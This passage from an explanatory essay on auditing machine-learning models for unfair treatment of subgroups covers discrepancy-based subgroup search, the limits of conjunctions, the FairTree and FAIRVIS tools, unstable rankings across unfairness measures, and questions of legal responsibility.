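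They tested this on ten data sets from the 2018 US Census survey. In half of them, they compared people with different outcomes in California, such as high and low earners, and in the other half they compared the populations of two states. The census data allow up to 5,772,124,799 subgroups, according to Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025), whose software toolkit *humancompatible.detect* includes the method. The solver nearly always found the best conjunction and proved it was the best within ten minutes. The 13 exceptions were all in data sets with many people and many attributes. One older measure, maximum mean discrepancy, gave similarly stable estimates from small samples, but it doesn't identify a subgroup.

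Matilla and colleagues demonstrate the toolkit on invented data in which approval rates are equal across races and across age bands. The toolkit returns "Race = Blue AND Age = 0-18" with a discrepancy of 0.111, meaning that the subgroup's share of one outcome is 11.1 percentage points larger than its share of the other. The gap in approval rates can be much larger, especially for a small subgroup.

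MSD and Kearns and colleagues' weighted gap are always largest for the same subgroup, so MSD also favours large groups. If a model accepts half of 100,000 applicants and rejects all ten members of some group, that group's discrepancy is only 0.0002, even though it meets the minimum size of ten for inclusion in the search.

### Training with the same search

In 2026, Němeček and colleagues also used the search to train models. A solver produces a candidate model, then a second search looks for a subgroup that exceeds the tolerance. If it finds one, the solver runs again with a constraint added for that subgroup. The constraints limit the weighted gap in false positive rates, and the search uses the discrepancy only to find violations. For conjunctions, searching by discrepancy or by weighted gap worked about equally well.

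A developer can't use the same tolerance for the weighted gap and the discrepancy, because the discrepancy is the weighted gap divided by the product of the model's acceptance and rejection rates. If a model accepts half of all applicants, a weighted gap of 0.01 corresponds to a discrepancy of 0.04. If it accepts 5%, the same gap corresponds to 0.21.

Limiting the search to conjunctions also produced more accurate models than constraining linear threshold groups. Every conjunction is also a linear threshold group, so conjunctions impose fewer restrictions, but they give weaker protection to anyone whose disadvantage does not fit a conjunction.

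### What conjunctions miss

Suppose there are five disadvantages, each of which affects half the population independently of the others, and a model rejects everyone with at least three of them. A linear threshold can express this simple rule by counting disadvantages. The group it describes contains everyone who was rejected and no one who was accepted, so its discrepancy is 1. No conjunction has a discrepancy above 0.375. Several reach that value, including any single disadvantage, which 69% of rejected people and 31% of accepted people have. An auditor who reported the people with one particular disadvantage would be right that the group is worse off, but would miss the rule that causes this.

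Conjunctions also require the auditor to divide continuous attributes into bands. If a model's acceptance rate is 20 points too low for people aged 36 to 45, and the bands are 31 to 40 and 41 to 50, each band may show a gap of only 10 points. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids this by adapting a method from psychological testing that works directly on continuous attributes. It also separates consistent errors in one direction from errors that only vary more, which helps an engineer diagnose the problem.

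### Choosing among thousands of candidates

Even with simple descriptions and a minimum size, there can be too many subgroups for anyone to read. In *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) studied how easily people could reverse a model's decision by changing attributes such as their occupation or working hours. They used the 10,205 people in their test portion of the Adult data for whom the model predicted a low income. To compare races, they listed every combination of feature values that covered at least 1% of the white people and at least 1% of the non-white people in this set, which produced 16,621 subgroups. The same procedure for men and women produced 12,880.

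Kavouras and colleagues ranked subgroups by 12 measures of unfairness, but the rankings often differed, so ranking did not settle which subgroups to report. In their comparison of races, 2,545 subgroups tied for first place on one measure, while several other measures each ranked a single subgroup first.

One of the subgroups tied for most unfair in the comparison of men and women was white people aged 42 to 50 who had never married and lived outside a family. The measure was based on the smallest single change that would reverse the decision for at least 70% of each sex. Marrying would reverse it for 70.49% of the women, but no change reached 70% for the men, so the subgroup's unfairness score was infinite. The subgroup ranked 2,950th on a simpler measure, the difference between the shares of men and women who could reverse the decision, which was 11 percentage points.

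The 70.49% apparently represents 43 of 61 women. If marriage had reversed the decision for one fewer woman, neither sex would have reached 70%, and the subgroup would have moved from joint first place to perfectly fair. An auditor should therefore choose the measure before seeing the rankings, and check whether a small change in the threshold would reorder them.

Another approach is to let an expert choose. Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues (2019), in *FAIRVIS*, present a visual tool for cases where nobody has decided in advance which groups matter. It clusters similar people and describes each cluster by the features that vary least within it. The variation of a feature is its entropy:

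−Σ (share with each value) × log(share with that value)

A cluster that is 99% male has an entropy of 0.06 for sex, while an even split has 0.69. The user can hide small clusters, sort the rest by a measure such as the false positive rate, and compare similar ones. If two subgroups differ in one feature and the model performs equally badly on both, that feature may not matter and a broader description may be better.

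These descriptions carry the same risk as descriptions of photograph slices. A cluster that is 99% male and 90% married does not contain every married man, so the model may work well for married men in general. But the tool also lets users define a subgroup directly, so anyone who suspects a problem with married men can check all of them.

An expert can dismiss accidental combinations and recognise groups with a history of discrimination. But two experts may choose different subgroups from the same list, and an expert employed by the developer may have reasons to overlook some. If the auditor publishes the full list and the reasons for each choice, others can challenge the selection.

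### Holding someone responsible

A subgroup that helps a developer correct a model may be of little use to the people in it. Members of the 18-term group don't know they belong to it, so they can't compare their experiences or bring a complaint together. A regulator with the formula could tell each of them that they belong, but they still couldn't explain to a court what they had in common.

The strongest argument that it shouldn't matter whether a subgroup has a name follows from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' reasoning. If a lender's own data could have revealed the subgroup, the lender could have corrected its scores, and a member who was refused a loan has lost as much as someone in a named group. This is a reason to hold the lender responsible for carelessness, but not for discrimination, which on most accounts requires a connection to a protected attribute or a socially salient group.

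A regulator also needs a standard for judging carelessness. It would have to set the family of rules, the minimum subgroup size and the tolerance in advance, then confirm the disparity on data not used in the search. Otherwise, a developer could fairly reply that the auditor had searched until something turned up.

An auditor can also use an unnamed subgroup to find one that people recognise, by measuring how many of its members are women, Roma or disabled and then checking how the model treats everyone in those groups. In the data that produced the 18-term formula, the worst conjunction was "female and white". Its disparity is smaller than that of the formula's subgroup, but its members would know they belonged to it.

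The women whose risk COMPAS apparently overestimated are an intermediate case. The group's description is readable, but its list of ratings looks partly accidental. A woman in the group has good reason to want her score corrected. But to accuse the developer of discriminating against women, she would need evidence about a broader group, such as all women charged with misdemeanours, and that evidence would have to come from defendants who were not in the original search.
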